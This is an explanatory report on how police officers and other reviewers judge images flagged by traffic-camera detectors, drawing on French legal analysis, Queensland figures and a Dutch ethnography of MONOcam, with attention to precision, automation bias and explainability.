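# What Human Reviewers Need to See and Understand When Artificial Intelligence Flags an Image

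## What a person who reviews a flagged image has to decide

Image-recognition software now does the first round of sorting in many kinds of camera surveillance. Roadside cameras photograph drivers through the windscreen, and software searches the pictures for a hand-held phone or an unfastened seat belt. Other systems look for cars in bus lanes, for weapons or abandoned bags in live video, or for the faces of wanted people in a crowd. The software usually selects images for a person to confirm or reject, rather than issuing a fine or sending a guard itself. *L’IA explicable appliquée à la détection de ceintures et de téléphones* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2023) describes this arrangement as the system proposing and the human deciding, in a study of the seat-belt and phone cameras that French companies were then developing.

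A flagged image is one that an image-recognition model (the detector) has selected as probably showing a violation, a threat or a wanted person. The reviewer, who may be a police officer, a contractor or a control-room operator, confirms or rejects the flag.

### From the camera to the fine

In the French design, a roadside camera films passing vehicles and the detector analyses the video. The detector is a neural network, a model with millions of internal numbers that engineers adjust by training it on example images. It gives each picture a score that can be read loosely as confidence that the picture shows a violation. No officer sees pictures that score below a threshold chosen by the system's operator. Those that score above it go to a national processing centre in Rennes, where a police officer looks at each one and decides whether to record an offence. French law presumes that the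 officer's finding is correct, so a driver who disagrees has to prove it wrong.

The presumption protects an ordinary speed camera's finding because nobody can measure a car's speed by looking at a photograph. The cameras' low error rate, which Gornet and Maxwell put at around one in a million, justifies this protection. They put the error rate for the belt and phone detectors at about one percent, and sometimes ten percent or more. That is far too high for automatic fines, so the review by the officer in Rennes matters a great deal.

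Queensland, in Australia, runs a longer version of the same pipeline, and the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) contains a full year of counts for it. In 2024 the detector made 208.4 million assessments (one photograph can count twice, once for the phone and once for the belt). Staff at the company that owns the cameras reviewed 2.7 million flagged assessments, rejected roughly nineteen in twenty, and sent about 137,000 possible offences to the state's revenue office. Two people there looked at each one, and the office dropped about one in six. The state issued about 114,000 fines, some of which it later withdrew, and drivers could still go to court.

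A live video alert reaches the reviewer by the same route, but it leads to a check in person rather than a fine or a letter in the post. Somebody goes to look at the bag, or an officer stops a person in the street and asks for identification. The reviewer may have had only seconds to decide.

### Four questions about one picture

To confirm or reject a flag, the reviewer has to decide whether the image is good enough to judge, whether the object or act is there, whether it meets the legal or operational definition, and whether it belongs to the right vehicle, person or place.

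A reviewer first has to decide whether the image is clear enough to judge, because if it isn't, the flag cannot be confirmed. According to Gornet and Maxwell, an officer in France cannot record an offence if the image leaves it unclear whether there was one. A high score from the detector does not make up for a blurred image. Glare, rain and a bad camera angle can change a detector's results considerably, and there is no reason to expect human reviewers to be unaffected.

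Deciding whether the object or act is there is harder for belts than for phones, because the reviewer has to establish that something is missing, and a missing belt looks a lot like a hidden one. Fakti.bg's *Woman fined for violating traffic rules because of her large breasts* describes such a case in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, though this account from a Bulgarian news site deserves only modest weight. A passenger had reportedly fastened her belt but was hunched over her smartphone when the camera caught her, and her posture, her figure and the camera angle hid the strap. An automated system issued the fine, and an officer cancelled it after examining the high-resolution footage. A reviewer therefore has to distinguish a belt that is not visible from one that is not worn.

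The reviewer also has to decide whether what the image shows meets the definition in the rule. British law forbids drivers to hold and use a phone, or any other device that can send or receive data, even while waiting at a red light. B P Collins' *AI Traffic Cameras Become Central To Broader Road Safety Plans*, a law firm's guide for motorists, lists what a driver might dispute: whether the image clearly shows a hand-held device, whether the driver was "holding and using" it, and whether it could send or receive data. A reviewer who is certain that there is a dark rectangle in the driver's hand may still have to decide the last two points. A control-room reviewer makes the same kind of decision but works from an instruction instead of a statute. The instruction might set how long a bag must stand alone before it counts as abandoned.

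Finally, the reviewer has to link the image to a person. In traffic work this is mostly done through the number plate, and the common problems are a misread plate, a cloned plate, and a car that its owner has sold or reported stolen. The view through the windscreen doesn't reveal any of these. With facial recognition, making the right link is nearly the whole decision, because the reviewer has no act to look for and only has to judge whether the face is the one on the list.

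A sharp photograph can settle the first two of these questions, but it only sometimes settles the question of definition. To establish the link to a vehicle or person, the reviewer often needs a register, a map or a second picture.

### Evidence and explanation

When a detector flags a photograph of a driver with a hand at one ear, the photograph is evidence about whether the violation happened. So are a second frame taken a moment later, the location, the road signs, and any exemption the driver holds. A heatmap, a colour overlay marking the parts of the image that most affected the detector's score, is an explanation of why the detector flagged the image. If it highlights the hand, that does not show whether the hand holds a phone.

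A 2025 paper from the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, reproduces a picture of a banana that a model classified as a handgun, with a heatmap of the regions behind the mistake (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*). An engineer can use the heatmap to find out what the model picked up on, but a guard needs only the picture to see that the object is a banana. Gornet and Maxwell make the same distinction: the image is enough to establish that an error occurred, but finding its source requires an individual explanation. They also claim that most reviewers need only the image.

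A heatmap or a drawn rectangle can direct the reviewer to a small grey object in a dark footwell, and what the reviewer then sees there is evidence. It can also make an unimportant part of the image look important. Zocholl and colleagues warn that an impressive visual explanation may entice a person to accept a wrong result.

### What the threshold does to the reviewer's work

The threshold decides what kind of pile lands on the reviewer's desk. The following numbers are invented, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

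Suppose 100,000 drivers pass a camera and 0.5% of them, 500 people, are holding a phone. With a loose threshold, the detector catches 90% of the 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,500. With a strict threshold, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01%. A false alarm is a flagged image that does not show what the detector is meant to find. A miss is a real violation that the detector does not flag or that the reviewer rejects. The table counts only the violations that the detector does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged images that are correct.

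| Invented example | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 450 | 300 |
| False alarms | 995 | about 10 |
| Misses by the detector | 50 | 200 |
| Images to review | 1,445 | about 310 |
| Precision | 31% | 97% |

A detector that catches nine phone users in ten and bothers only one innocent driver in a hundred sounds excellent, and yet more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. The cause is the rarity of the offence. If *p* is the share of drivers who break the rule, *s* the share of those whom the detector catches, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, then

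$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If phone use drops to 0.1% of drivers, perhaps because the cameras are working, the loose threshold gives 90 correct flags and 999 false alarms, a precision of 8%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

People often misjudge how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook example from medicine. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Physicians asked how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer often answer 80%. A reviewer who has heard that the detector "catches 90%" can easily make the same mistake and treat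 each flag as almost certainly correct.

It also matters for reading press releases. In October 2026 the West Midlands Combined Authority announced, in *"Belt up and switch off" Mayor issues urgent warning*, that a camera trial in Birmingham and Wolverhampton had spotted nearly 19,000 driving violations in two weeks. Further down, the announcement describes them as "potential" offences, including 1,920 for phone use. At the invented precisions above, either about 600 or about 1,860 of those 1,920 flags would be correct. Human operators checked a sample of 8,024 images for accuracy, but the announcement does not include their results. No one was fined, because it was a trial.

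With the loose threshold, most flagged images are false alarms, so the reviewer usually answers no. A reviewer who confirmed every flag would fine 995 innocent people and would soon hear about it. With the strict threshold, the reviewer says yes about thirty times for every no and has to stay alert for the rare false alarm. It will probably be hard to spot, because a false alarm that passes a strict threshold is likely to show something that looks very much like a phone.

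Which threshold is safer for innocent drivers depends on the reviewer, so choosing one sensibly requires knowing how well reviewers perform at each setting. Suppose that a reviewer at the loose setting confirms all the correct flags and one in a hundred of the false alarms. About 10 drivers get a fine they did not deserve. The strict setting leads to the same number of wrongful fines if the reviewer confirms all 310 flags without looking, but the loose setting catches 150 more people who were on the phone. If the reviewer at the loose setting instead confirms one in twenty of the false alarms, the wrongful fines rise to about 50, and the strict setting is safer for innocent drivers.

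In either case, reviewers don't see the violations the detector misses, though they see its false alarms every day. When a reviewer rejects a false alarm, a record of the error remains that someone can study. Gornet and Maxwell point out that a violation below the threshold leaves no such record.

### Relying on the detector the right amount

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Gornet and Maxwell expect it to grow as the threshold rises, until the review is a formality and the algorithm is really making decisions that appear to be human. They recognize that operators still have reason to raise the threshold. The law presumes the officer's finding to be right, and wrongful accusations are the error everyone most wants to avoid, so the obvious remedy is to send officers only glaring cases. But officers would then become less vigilant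 and more likely to miss the errors that remain. Gornet and Maxwell did not test this on officers, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

A reviewer who has seen many false alarms may also start rejecting correct flags out of habit. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the detector's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a chapter on police work, describe it as neither stubbornly rejecting recommendations nor complacently accepting them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure these things, adds that the person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and must act on the difference. A reviewer who accepts 97% of flags because 97% are correct, and picks the 3% to reject at random, does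 not meet this condition.

Von Felten and colleagues measure reliance by having a person judge a case alone, see the machine's advice, then judge again. If the person was right and the advice wrong, the person can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). If the person was wrong and the advice right, the person can switch (correct reliance on the AI) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance). When person and machine agree from the start, the case can't be used to measure reliance, because the person may have reached the same view independently.

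Reviewers at real review desks don't make a first judgement alone, because every image arrives with advice that it probably shows a violation. A log showing that a reviewer confirmed 300 of 310 flags is therefore as consistent with inattention as with careful work. To tell them apart, the operator would have to include images whose correct answer it already knows, and count the wrong flags the reviewer rejects separately from the correct flags the reviewer accepts. A single total would hide the difference between these two counts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that participants who received written explanations followed correct advice more often (74.6% against 69.9%) but were no better at overriding wrong advice (37.7% against 40.0%).

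### Other people who want an explanation

Several people, including the reviewer, have a claim to know how the detector works, and many arguments about explanation go wrong because each side has a different person in mind. Télécom Paris, the engineering school where Gornet and Maxwell work, has published a framework for choosing the level of explanation that starts from who will receive it, in what setting, how much harm the system could do and what the law requires.

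The person accused wants to know whether there has been a mistake and how to contest it. Gornet and Maxwell think the photograph is usually enough for a phone or seat-belt fine, since it can reveal a wrong number plate or a hopeless blur. They make an exception for a driver who challenges the system as a whole, for instance because it picks out certain types or colours of car more readily than others. One photograph cannot settle such a claim. Zocholl and colleagues consider a street identity check after a facial recognition match, and find that an explanation is most useful to a person flagged by mistake. A fugitive knows why the police stopped him, but an innocent passer-by needs to know why the system matched her to somebody else, which a picture of her own face would not explain.

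The operator of the system is responsible for thousands of decisions at a time and has to defend the settings. If the detector sends only images with a score of 98% or more, the operator has to explain why the threshold is 98% and how many missed violations are acceptable to avoid one false alarm. The operator and the detector's designers also need to know what causes errors so that they can fix them. Zocholl and colleagues describe how a detector of faked images could come to rely on file size and format because the fakes in its training set differed from the real pictures in those respects. Its test results would look fine until someone gave it fakes in another format, and a reviewer judging single images would be unlikely to notice the cause.

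A certifier has to decide whether the device should go on the road. France's national testing laboratory approves speed cameras that complete several hundred trials without a failure. A detector with an error rate of a few percent will not pass that test, so the laboratory has been looking at certifying the process a company uses to design, train and test its model. For that it needs transparency, meaning access to information about the system such as its documentation, test results and error rates. This matters much more to the certifier than a heatmap of any one driver.

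The regulator wants much of the same paperwork but is more interested in fairness. It wants to know what rate of false alarms the operator tolerates, whether anyone has tested the detector for bias, and whether the detector finds violations more easily in some vehicles or on some body shapes. Gornet and Maxwell add that an assessment should cover whether the human control works once the system is in use. To assess that, the regulator has to examine the reviewers as well as the detector, including how many images they see in an hour and how often they reject a flag.

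## The French argument that a seat-belt or phone image explains itself

A French speed camera sends a message with the speed, the time, the camera's number and the number plate, and whoever reads it has to trust the speed reading. Gornet and Maxwell contrast this with phone and seat-belt detectors, whose pictures the officer in Rennes can check, so that a human finds the offence rather than the machine. They conclude that the officer and the driver usually need only the picture, because it "speaks for itself".

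They analyzed statutes, certification rules and the planned workflow. They did not test how well officers judge such pictures, so the argument depends on whether its premises are true.

### Why road trials stop working

French rules set numerical error limits for the existing cameras. A fixed speed camera in service may be wrong by up to 5 km/h at speeds below 100 km/h, and by up to 5% above that. A red-light camera must not flag any innocent driver in a test of at least 100 vehicles, though it may miss up to 10% of offenders. The authorities preferred letting some offenders go to accusing anyone wrongly.

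This kind of test suits a device that almost never fails. If a device errs with probability *e* on each trial, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-e)^n$$

Gornet and Maxwell mention several hundred trials, and this calculation assumes 300. With their figure of one error in a million for existing cameras, the chance of passing is 99.97%. With an error rate of 1%, the low end of their range for phone and belt detectors, it is about 5%. At 10% it is effectively zero. A detector with a 1% error rate would nearly always fail the test, but it might still be useful if an officer carefully checked its results.

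A pass doesn't prove much either. By the same formula, a device with a 1% error rate passes a 100-vehicle test more than a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is as low as one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million trials without a failure. Gornet and Maxwell acknowledge that 100 vehicles without an error guarantee little about results for a much larger number of vehicles. They cite no measurement for the one-in-a-million figure, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

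Weather, light and viewing angle hardly affect a speed camera, but they add another difficulty for an image detector. Error-free performance on a bright, dry morning is weak evidence that the detector will be accurate on a wet November evening.

Certifying the development process instead would require a company to document its training images and their labels, its choice of algorithm, how it evaluates the detector and how it handles errors. These records are useful, but knowing what data went into a detector isn't necessarily enough to judge how well it performs. The certificate would also cover only the algorithm, although a fine depends on both the detector and an officer. A well-documented detector could be certified even if the officers in Rennes let through most of its false alarms.

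### A phone that is there and a belt that is missing

The same camera is used to detect both offences. The detector flags a phone violation when it finds a phone and a seat-belt violation when it fails to find a belt. A driver can therefore be wrongly accused of using a phone if the detector misidentifies another object as one, or of not wearing a seat belt if it misses the belt.

| | Detector reports an object that is not there | Detector overlooks an object that is there |
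|---|---|---|
| Phone | Innocent driver accused | Violation missed |
| Seat belt | Violation missed | Innocent driver accused |

Making the detector more cautious about reporting objects will protect innocent drivers from phone fines but expose belted drivers to seat-belt fines. Gornet and Maxwell suggest that the two offences may need separate rules. That seems right for officers as much as for software, because glare that hides a phone lets a guilty driver go free, while glare that hides a belt makes an innocent driver look guilty.

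### The argument in steps

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can classify pictures of everyday things as well as a computer can, and they don't need to understand the computer's calculations to do it.
2. The violation is visible in the picture.
3. If the picture leaves it unclear whether there was a violation, the officer may not record one.
4. The picture is therefore enough for the officer to confirm or reject the flag, and for the driver to discover a mistake.
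5. Explanations of the detector's output are for designers, operators, certifiers and regulators, who have to find out why mistakes happen.

Gornet and Maxwell contrast a seat-belt or phone image with a risk score that software gives a person. Nobody can check the score by looking at it, but an officer who looks at a photograph of a driver with a phone at her ear can reach the same conclusion without the software.

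The claim about human ability is the least supported part of the French argument, which offers no experiment to back it. A person can almost certainly recognize a phone without knowing anything about neural networks. It is less obvious that officers do well on the pictures that reach them, which show people through a windscreen, from above or the side, and which the detector has already selected because they look like violations. Being as good as the computer is also a low standard when the computer is wrong in one case out of a hundred, or in one out of ten. In Queensland, staff at the revenue office dropped about one in six of the possible offences that the camera company's reviewers had passed. Some of those may have been dropped for reasons unrelated to the driver's hands or belt, but the figure is a reason not to assume that two people will always see the same thing.

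Knowing which errors the detector often makes could also help an officer, and no single picture shows this. If the detector often mistook dark wallets for phones, for example, an officer who knew this would look harder at anything that might be a wallet. Gornet and Maxwell want designers and operators to study such errors, but they do not list them among the things an officer needs to know.

Whether the violation is visible depends on the offence. The French rule concerns a phone held in the hand, so a clear picture of the hand and the phone shows most of what the officer needs to see. For a missing belt, the officer has to see the part of the shoulder and chest where the strap would run, and then see that no strap crosses it. Black on black is hard for people to see, so the officer may miss a dark belt on a dark coat. Gornet and Maxwell describe a detector with the same problem in their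 example of a counterfactual explanation, meaning a small change to the image that would have reversed the detector's output. The detector would have found the belt if the driver had worn a white T-shirt.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of drivers don't wear a belt, and that clothing, posture or a reflection hides the strap in 1% of pictures of those who do. Out of 10,000 drivers, 200 are unbelted and 98 are wearing a belt that nobody can see, so about a third of the pictures without a visible strap show an innocent driver. If 1% of hand-held phones were also impossible to see, a few offenders would escape, but no innocent driver would be affected. A person can therefore identify a missing belt as reliably as a visible phone only if the picture clearly shows where the belt should be.

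The rule applies only if the driver's seat has a belt fitted. An old car may have none, and a photograph may also not show whether there is one.

The ban on recording an offence from an unclear picture is meant to catch difficult cases. It should work for blurred pictures, because anyone can see the blur, but it does much less for hidden belts. If a driver's coat hides her belt, a sharp photograph looks the same as one of a driver without a belt, and the officer has no reason to doubt it. Requiring the officer to identify where the strap should be, and to reject the flag if an arm or a fold of cloth covers that area, would deal with some of these cases. A second frame from a slightly different angle would deal with others. Both measures would improve the evidence. The French argument therefore survives the objection in one respect, because the officer needs a better view of the driver, which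 an explanation of why the detector flagged the image would not provide.

Gornet and Maxwell are more convincing about who does need explanations. They review heatmaps, counterfactuals and several other techniques, and judge most of them better suited to specialists than to police officers. They also give two reasons to investigate the detector itself. Drivers may put stickers or films on their cars to fool it, as some now use gadgets to avoid speed cameras. Someone involved in the design could also make the detector ignore cars that carry a secret mark, and an explanation of the detector's behaviour might reveal this. Officers reviewing flagged images would not discover either trick, because the cars would never be flagged.

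They then extend their conclusion to any system in which a person verifies the classification of an image, including the "smart video" then planned for the Paris Olympics. They argue that the human check works in the same way, with the software drawing attention to something and a person deciding. But similar procedures can involve very different images. French law already allows automatic cameras to enforce safe following distances, which on a motorway means about 73 metres at 130 km/h. As JDN's *Avec ces futurs radars, vous risquez une amende* points out, a photograph of two cars too close together does not show whether the rear driver was tailgating or the front driver had just cut in. The officer would need to see the preceding seconds to tell. So the argument does not carry over to every offence that the same roadside camera might one day be used to detect.

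### When officers see only the obvious cases

Gornet and Maxwell want officers to receive only glaring cases, and they expect automation bias as a result, which complicates their argument. With a high threshold for flagging, pictures are most likely to explain themselves, but officers are least likely to look at them carefully. A lower threshold keeps officers alert but adds many pictures that do not explain themselves.

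One reply is that a careless check does little harm if nearly all the flags are right. This argument has some force for phones, provided the operator has measured the error rate and does not simply trust the score. It is weaker for belts, because a high threshold should filter out low-confidence detections but may not remove the worst cases. If the strap is completely hidden, the detector may report with high confidence that there is no belt, and an officer who glances at the picture will agree.

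Gornet and Maxwell read Article 47 of France's 1978 data-protection law as barring the administration from using machine learning to make fully automated decisions. Each fine therefore needs an effective human check. If officers confirm every image the software flags, a driver could reasonably argue that her fine was an automated decision.

They end by asking, without answering, how to counter automation bias when officers receive only high-scoring images. Adding a heatmap seems unlikely to help, since an officer who has stopped studying the images won't study the heatmap either. Mixing in images with known answers would at least show whether officers were still looking. Setting separate thresholds for belts and phones would also make sense, because detection fails in different ways for the two offences. Neither measure fully removes the bias, but both let the operator find out how bad it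 is.

### What the law presumes and what the driver can ask for

Under Article L.130-9 of the French highway code, a finding is presumed correct only if an officially approved automatic device made it or took the images it is based on. Article R.130-11 extends this presumption to seat belts and hand-held phones. A driver accused on the evidence of a speed camera has few defences. She can show that her car could not have reached the alleged speed, that she no longer had the car, or that somebody had copied her number plate. With a belt or phone camera, the finding presumed correct is an officer's judgement of a picture.

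That judgement would have to be very accurate. If one flag in a hundred is wrong, officers could let through no more than one false alarm in 10,000 for the fines to be as reliable as Gornet and Maxwell say speed cameras are. France's existing cameras produced 21.8 million offence files in 2025, according to the official performance report published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. If phone and belt cameras ever sent that many flags to Rennes, officers would have to find about 218,000 false alarms a year and miss no more than 22. The real volume might be far smaller, but officers would still have to catch the same share of false alarms. Nobody has shown that they can, and approving the camera would not show it either.

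The presumption also weakens the claim that the picture is enough for the driver. If her belt was hidden in the photograph, she has to prove that she was wearing it, and a judge won't be able to see it there any better than the officer could. She would want other frames from the same pass, or high-resolution footage of the kind that reportedly cleared the passenger in Krasnoyarsk.

Under French law, when the administration bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm, that person can ask how much and in what way the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from, what operations it performed, and which parameters it applied to their case and how they were weighted. The administration must answer in an intelligible form. For a neural network, the parameters could be millions of numbers. To supply them, the administration would have to keep the image and a copy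 of the model as it was when it flagged the image. Gornet and Maxwell conclude that this information would be of little interest to a driver who can look at the picture.

The argument is persuasive about the algorithm's parameters. Under the framework from Télécom Paris, an explanation is worth providing only if its benefits exceed its costs, and storing unreadable numbers for every fine would surely fail that test. But the right to know how far the algorithm contributed is more useful. The driver could learn that software picked her out, that an officer then checked the picture, and perhaps what threshold the operator had set, none of which the picture shows. Gornet and Maxwell accept this point in their recommendations, which call for an explanation of the whole decision chain, including the human part.

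### No approved phone or belt camera in France

As of early November 2026, France had not approved any camera to enforce the phone and seat-belt rules. Olcina (2026), in *Plus de 400 nouveaux radars urbains vont être déployés en France*, reports that the government plans to add 410 compact urban cameras in 2027, first to enforce speed limits and red lights. The cameras could later enforce the phone and belt rules, but there is no date for approving their image-recognition systems.

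The delay has been long. In a written question to the interior minister, the member of parliament Morel-À-L'Huissier described 1,200 "turret" cameras from the company Idemia that were approved only for speed, red lights and level crossings. Their video module was eventually supposed to detect phones and missing seat belts. In slides from July 2023, Gornet and Maxwell said that systems were being tested on some motorways and that approval by the national laboratory was under way. Their paper says the laboratory was still working out a new approval procedure, which is probably a more accurate account of the progress.

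French television then announced in December 2025 that the cameras would soon start issuing these fines. Demotivateur's *Non, les radars ne flasheront pas votre téléphone ni votre ceinture* traces the story to a sentence in an annex to the 2025 budget, which said new offences "could" follow if the technology and the approval allowed it. The road-safety authority called the reports "pure disinformation" and said nobody had started an approval procedure. It told The Connexion, an English-language newspaper, that detecting the new offences was legally possible but the equipment was "still undergoing studies" (*France speed cameras 2026*).

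According to Caradisiac's *Les nouveaux radars à IA sont prêts pour vous verbaliser*, two camera models already installed in some French towns can detect phones and missing belts, and approval is probably only months away. Car journalists have been making similar forecasts for some time, so this one deserves caution. Buzzarena's *En 2027, la France va doubler le nombre de ses radars* (2026) reports that the plans for 2027 still include further work on video analysis for both offences.

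One encouraging precedent is a device for car-sharing lanes that the government approved in April 2024, which uses cameras to look for people driving alone. That offence also involves something missing, in this case a passenger, so French officials have evidently been willing to approve at least one device that looks for an absence. For phones and belts, though, there are still no French figures on how many flags officers confirm or reject, or how many fines drivers overturn.

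## How Dutch police officers judge photographs of drivers holding phones

Dutch police have used a phone-detecting camera called MONOcam since July 2021, so the Netherlands has practical experience that France still lacks. Isabelle Donatz-Fest, then a doctoral researcher at Utrecht University, spent more than 120 hours with ten of the country's eleven MONOcam teams between November 2021 and September 2022, and often sat beside officers as they judged the pictures. Her study, *Values?* (Donatz-Fest, 2024), is an ethnography, based on watching people at work and talking to them. She says her results are neither fully representative nor exhaustive. They are good evidence that officers disagreed, and about what, but they cannot show how often officers were wrong because she did not measure error rates.

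Dutch law makes the officer's job easier than it is in Britain. ROADPOL's *Dutch Police Throw In MONOcam Against Driver Distraction*, an article from a European network of traffic police, explained when the camera was new that a driver breaks the rule simply by holding a device, so the police don't have to prove what the driver was doing with it. Drivers may still use a phone that sits in a holder, or hold one while the car is standing still. The officer therefore has to know that the car was moving, and the MONOcam screen includes evidence of movement with the photograph.

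### From the overpass to the fine

An officer puts the camera on a tripod on an overpass and runs a cable to a laptop in a police vehicle, which takes fifteen minutes at most. The camera takes eight photographs a second, and five deep-learning models process them. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the software first finds and reads the number plate. It then finds the matching windscreen, keeps only the driver's side, and searches it for hands, electronic devices and phone holders. If it finds a device that is in a hand and not in a holder, it saves the photographs as a possible offence.

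The laptop lists these flagged images. When the officer clicks on one, the screen shows a photograph of the driver, a photograph of the number plate, and the plate number as the software read it. The officer has to decide whether the driver is holding a device and whether the software read the plate correctly. The software deletes the pictures the officer rejects.

The officer exports the confirmed pictures to DigiBon, the program in which the police write their reports, and assigns each one to a colleague, which takes at least seven mouse clicks per picture. The colleague checks every picture again and can reject any of them. Under this double review, both people must approve a fine. The first officer then completes a report, which the program has mostly written already, and sends it to the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB), which collects the fine.

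The officer in the van usually has time to look carefully. One session log, Politie's *Mutatierapport* (2024), records 5,610 passing vehicles and 20 violations in six hours beside the A2 motorway at Boxtel. The log does not count the flagged images, so the detector's precision cannot be calculated from it. But with three or four violations an hour, haste is an unlikely cause of bad judgements unless false alarms are very common. Boredom is a more likely cause, since most officers sat in the van alone for hours, and some did paperwork or watched films and checked the list now and then.

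### What else the screen could have shown

The screen that Donatz-Fest describes shows the officer photographs and a plate reading. She mentions no detector score, no bounding box around the supposed phone and no other explanation of the flag. A box would probably be easy to add, since the software already searches separately for hands, devices and holders, and it would show the officer which object the software had taken for a phone. This would help with a small dark object low in the picture, but hardly at all with a phone in plain view, where the French claim that the image needs no explanation seems right.

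More photographs of the same driver would probably help more. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres between photographs. If the camera has a usable view of the driver for 20 metres, it takes five or six pictures in under a second. Donatz-Fest does not say whether the software keeps them all, but she describes the officer's screen as showing only one. With several in a row, an officer could see whether a dark patch stays in the hand, as a phone would, or moves across the glass, as a reflection would.

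A corner of the officers' screen also showed every passing vehicle, flagged or not, so that they could adjust the camera. They did not need this view to judge flagged images, but they used it to make up stories about the drivers and look out for people they knew. Once, an officer noticed that an innocent driver looked like a colleague, and that colleague received the photograph on WhatsApp. Donatz-Fest is fairly sympathetic, since she found that a bit of entertainment kept her alert too. Still, the officers' behaviour is a reason to be careful about showing reviewers extra pictures, because each one may show somebody who has done nothing wrong.

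### Written criteria and the rule about doubt

MONOcam's developers met the Public Prosecution Service to settle what counts as a violation, and they put the criteria in KIOSK, an interactive manual inside the software. The manual covers, for example, how many sections of a finger should be visible, and includes an instruction to look for a logo on the back of the phone. Officers can follow these instructions about evidence without knowing anything about the five models.

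The criteria still left a lot to the officer's judgement. Almost every officer Donatz-Fest observed had some version of the motto "when in doubt, throw it out", which she took as a sign of a critical attitude. Like the French ban on recording an offence from an unclear picture, the motto only protects a driver if the officer feels doubt, and officers differed widely in how readily they did. Some were very strict, while others accepted photographs in which the "phone" might just as well have been a pen.

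She watched one disagreement from start to finish. Jarno, an experienced user, and Johan, who had recently learned the system (both pseudonyms), were looking at a photograph with a clearly visible hand and a phone that was hard to make out. Jarno called it a hit because of the driver's posture and gaze. Johan objected that the hand was very small and not even a full finger was visible. Jarno then cited the motto himself, and they deleted the picture.

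Jarno's reasoning made some sense. A driver looking down at a raised hand is more likely to be holding a phone than one watching the road. But posture is indirect evidence, and a neural network trained on pictures of phone users may well have learned to respond to it too. If it did, an officer who infers a phone from posture is using the same clue that led to the flag, and the officer's judgement adds much less evidence than it seems to.

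Nobody can find out whether Jarno or Johan was right. Deleting rejected pictures protects the privacy of innocent drivers, but it also destroys the record officers could use to learn about the detector's usual mistakes and their own. Some teams got around this by marking pictures of innocent drivers as hits so they could download them and discuss them with colleagues. No one got a fine as a result, but the pictures left the protected system.

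Only one officer in each team, the "ambassador", took a formal course, and the other officers learned from the ambassador. At least two regional teams appointed a new ambassador during the study, but nobody organized a course for the new ambassadors. Some officers used MONOcam almost daily in spring and summer, while others used it only a few days a month. With these differences in training and practice, the officers probably did not all apply the manual in the same way.

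### Pictures that nobody could judge

Some photographs were too poor to show whether the driver was holding a phone. Coated windscreens came out blue, purple or orange and often hid the driver, even one who was probably using a phone. Donatz-Fest noticed this particularly on BMWs, Mercedes, Porsches and Teslas, though not on all of them. Sunlight from the wrong direction caused reflections or left the picture too dark, and too little light made it grainy. Rain interfered with the autofocus, and the software sometimes mistook windscreen wipers for phones. Many officers stayed in when it wasn't "good MONOcam-weather".

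The officers were right to reject these pictures, but doing so makes enforcement unequal, because a driver who has a coated windscreen or texts in the rain is less likely to be fined. A better camera, a different angle or a police officer at the roadside might have recovered some of these cases, but an explanation of the detector's output would not have.

### The number plates that an officer stopped checking

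While reviewing an obvious false alarm, an officer whom Donatz-Fest calls William noticed that the software had read a 1 as a 2 on a partly covered number plate. He rejected the picture, so the misreading did no harm. Then he remarked that he usually checked all the plates before closing the software, and realized that he hadn't checked any others that day. He went back through the list, found that the software had read all the rest correctly, and said, "That really makes you lazy."

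This looks like the automation bias that Gornet and Maxwell predict for a detector that is nearly always right. William was careful about phones, where he often saw the software make mistakes, but careless about plates, where he seldom did. He joked that it was good for the camera to be wrong sometimes because it forced him to pay attention. This is one officer on one day, and he may also have been more careful about phones because looking for them is the point of the job, while comparing characters is a chore. Both reasons probably contributed.

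A misread plate is a serious error because the fine goes to a stranger. The stranger can usually prove the error, though, since the photograph shows somebody else's car. A fine is much harder to contest when the driver's empty hand looks as if it holds a phone.

### Tim Hansen's fine

In November 2023 Tim Hansen, a Dutch developer of image-analysis software, received a 380-euro fine for using his phone at the wheel a month earlier. He could not remember doing so and looked up the photograph. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have reportedly caused harm, Hansen seems at first glance to be on the phone because his hand is at the side of his head, but a closer look shows that the hand is empty. He said he had been scratching his head.

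Hansen suggested that the police had trained the detector on many pictures of people with a phone at the ear and few or none of people with an empty hand there. The detector could then have learned that a hand near the ear is enough to indicate a phone. This is conjecture, since he could not test MONOcam. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* (2024), he describes a related experiment in which software recognized a pen in somebody's hand but mistook it for a toothbrush when it was close to the mouth. Image-recognition software can therefore judge an object by its surroundings, though this doesn't prove that the police software did.

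What is known about MONOcam only partly fits his theory. The Algorithm Register describes a search for a device in a hand, so an empty hand should not trigger it. But ROADPOL's article describes the camera as reacting to a "suspicious arm position", and Schmuck, a lawyer in Koblenz writing about the system for German drivers, mentions both the position of the hand or arm and the presence of a device. Donatz-Fest, though she wasn't writing about Hansen, gives more direct evidence that the software could flag raised hands without a phone in them. One of the flagged images she saw showed a driver holding up both middle fingers, and the officer rejected it.

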